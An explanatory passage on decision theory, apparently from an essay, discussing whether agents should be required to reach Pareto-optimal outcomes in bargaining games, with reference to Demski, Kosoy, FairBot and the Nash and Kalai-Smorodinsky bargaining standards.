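An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would do better if they both cooperated. In the number-writing game, every split of the full $10 is Pareto optimal, including the one that leaves the strong predictor with $1. Requiring agents to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes would therefore prevent waste but not exploitation.

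Demski favoured such a rule for agents that use the same algorithm, but not for dealings with just anyone. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, he pointed to repeated games, where some strategies reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with a fairly broad range of partners and are still very difficult to exploit. Kosoy doubted the rule and questioned whether this ability is essential to rationality. Demski also said he was pretty uncertain about what to require.

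The rule doesn't conflict with self-defence if it applies only between agents that use the same algorithm. A predictor that refuses half of all demands for $9 sometimes leaves both players with nothing, which isn't Pareto optimal. It has to accept that outcome to discourage greedy players, but it never has to refuse a copy of itself that asks for $5.

The programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also partly answer Kosoy's question about how similar the algorithms must be. FairBot and the simulating program work in quite different ways and still cooperate, so the algorithms can differ considerably when there is one obvious way to cooperate. They must be more alike when the players also have to divide something. A and B could still fight over $1.67 if their code were identical except that one followed Nash's standard and the other followed Kalai and Smorodinsky's.
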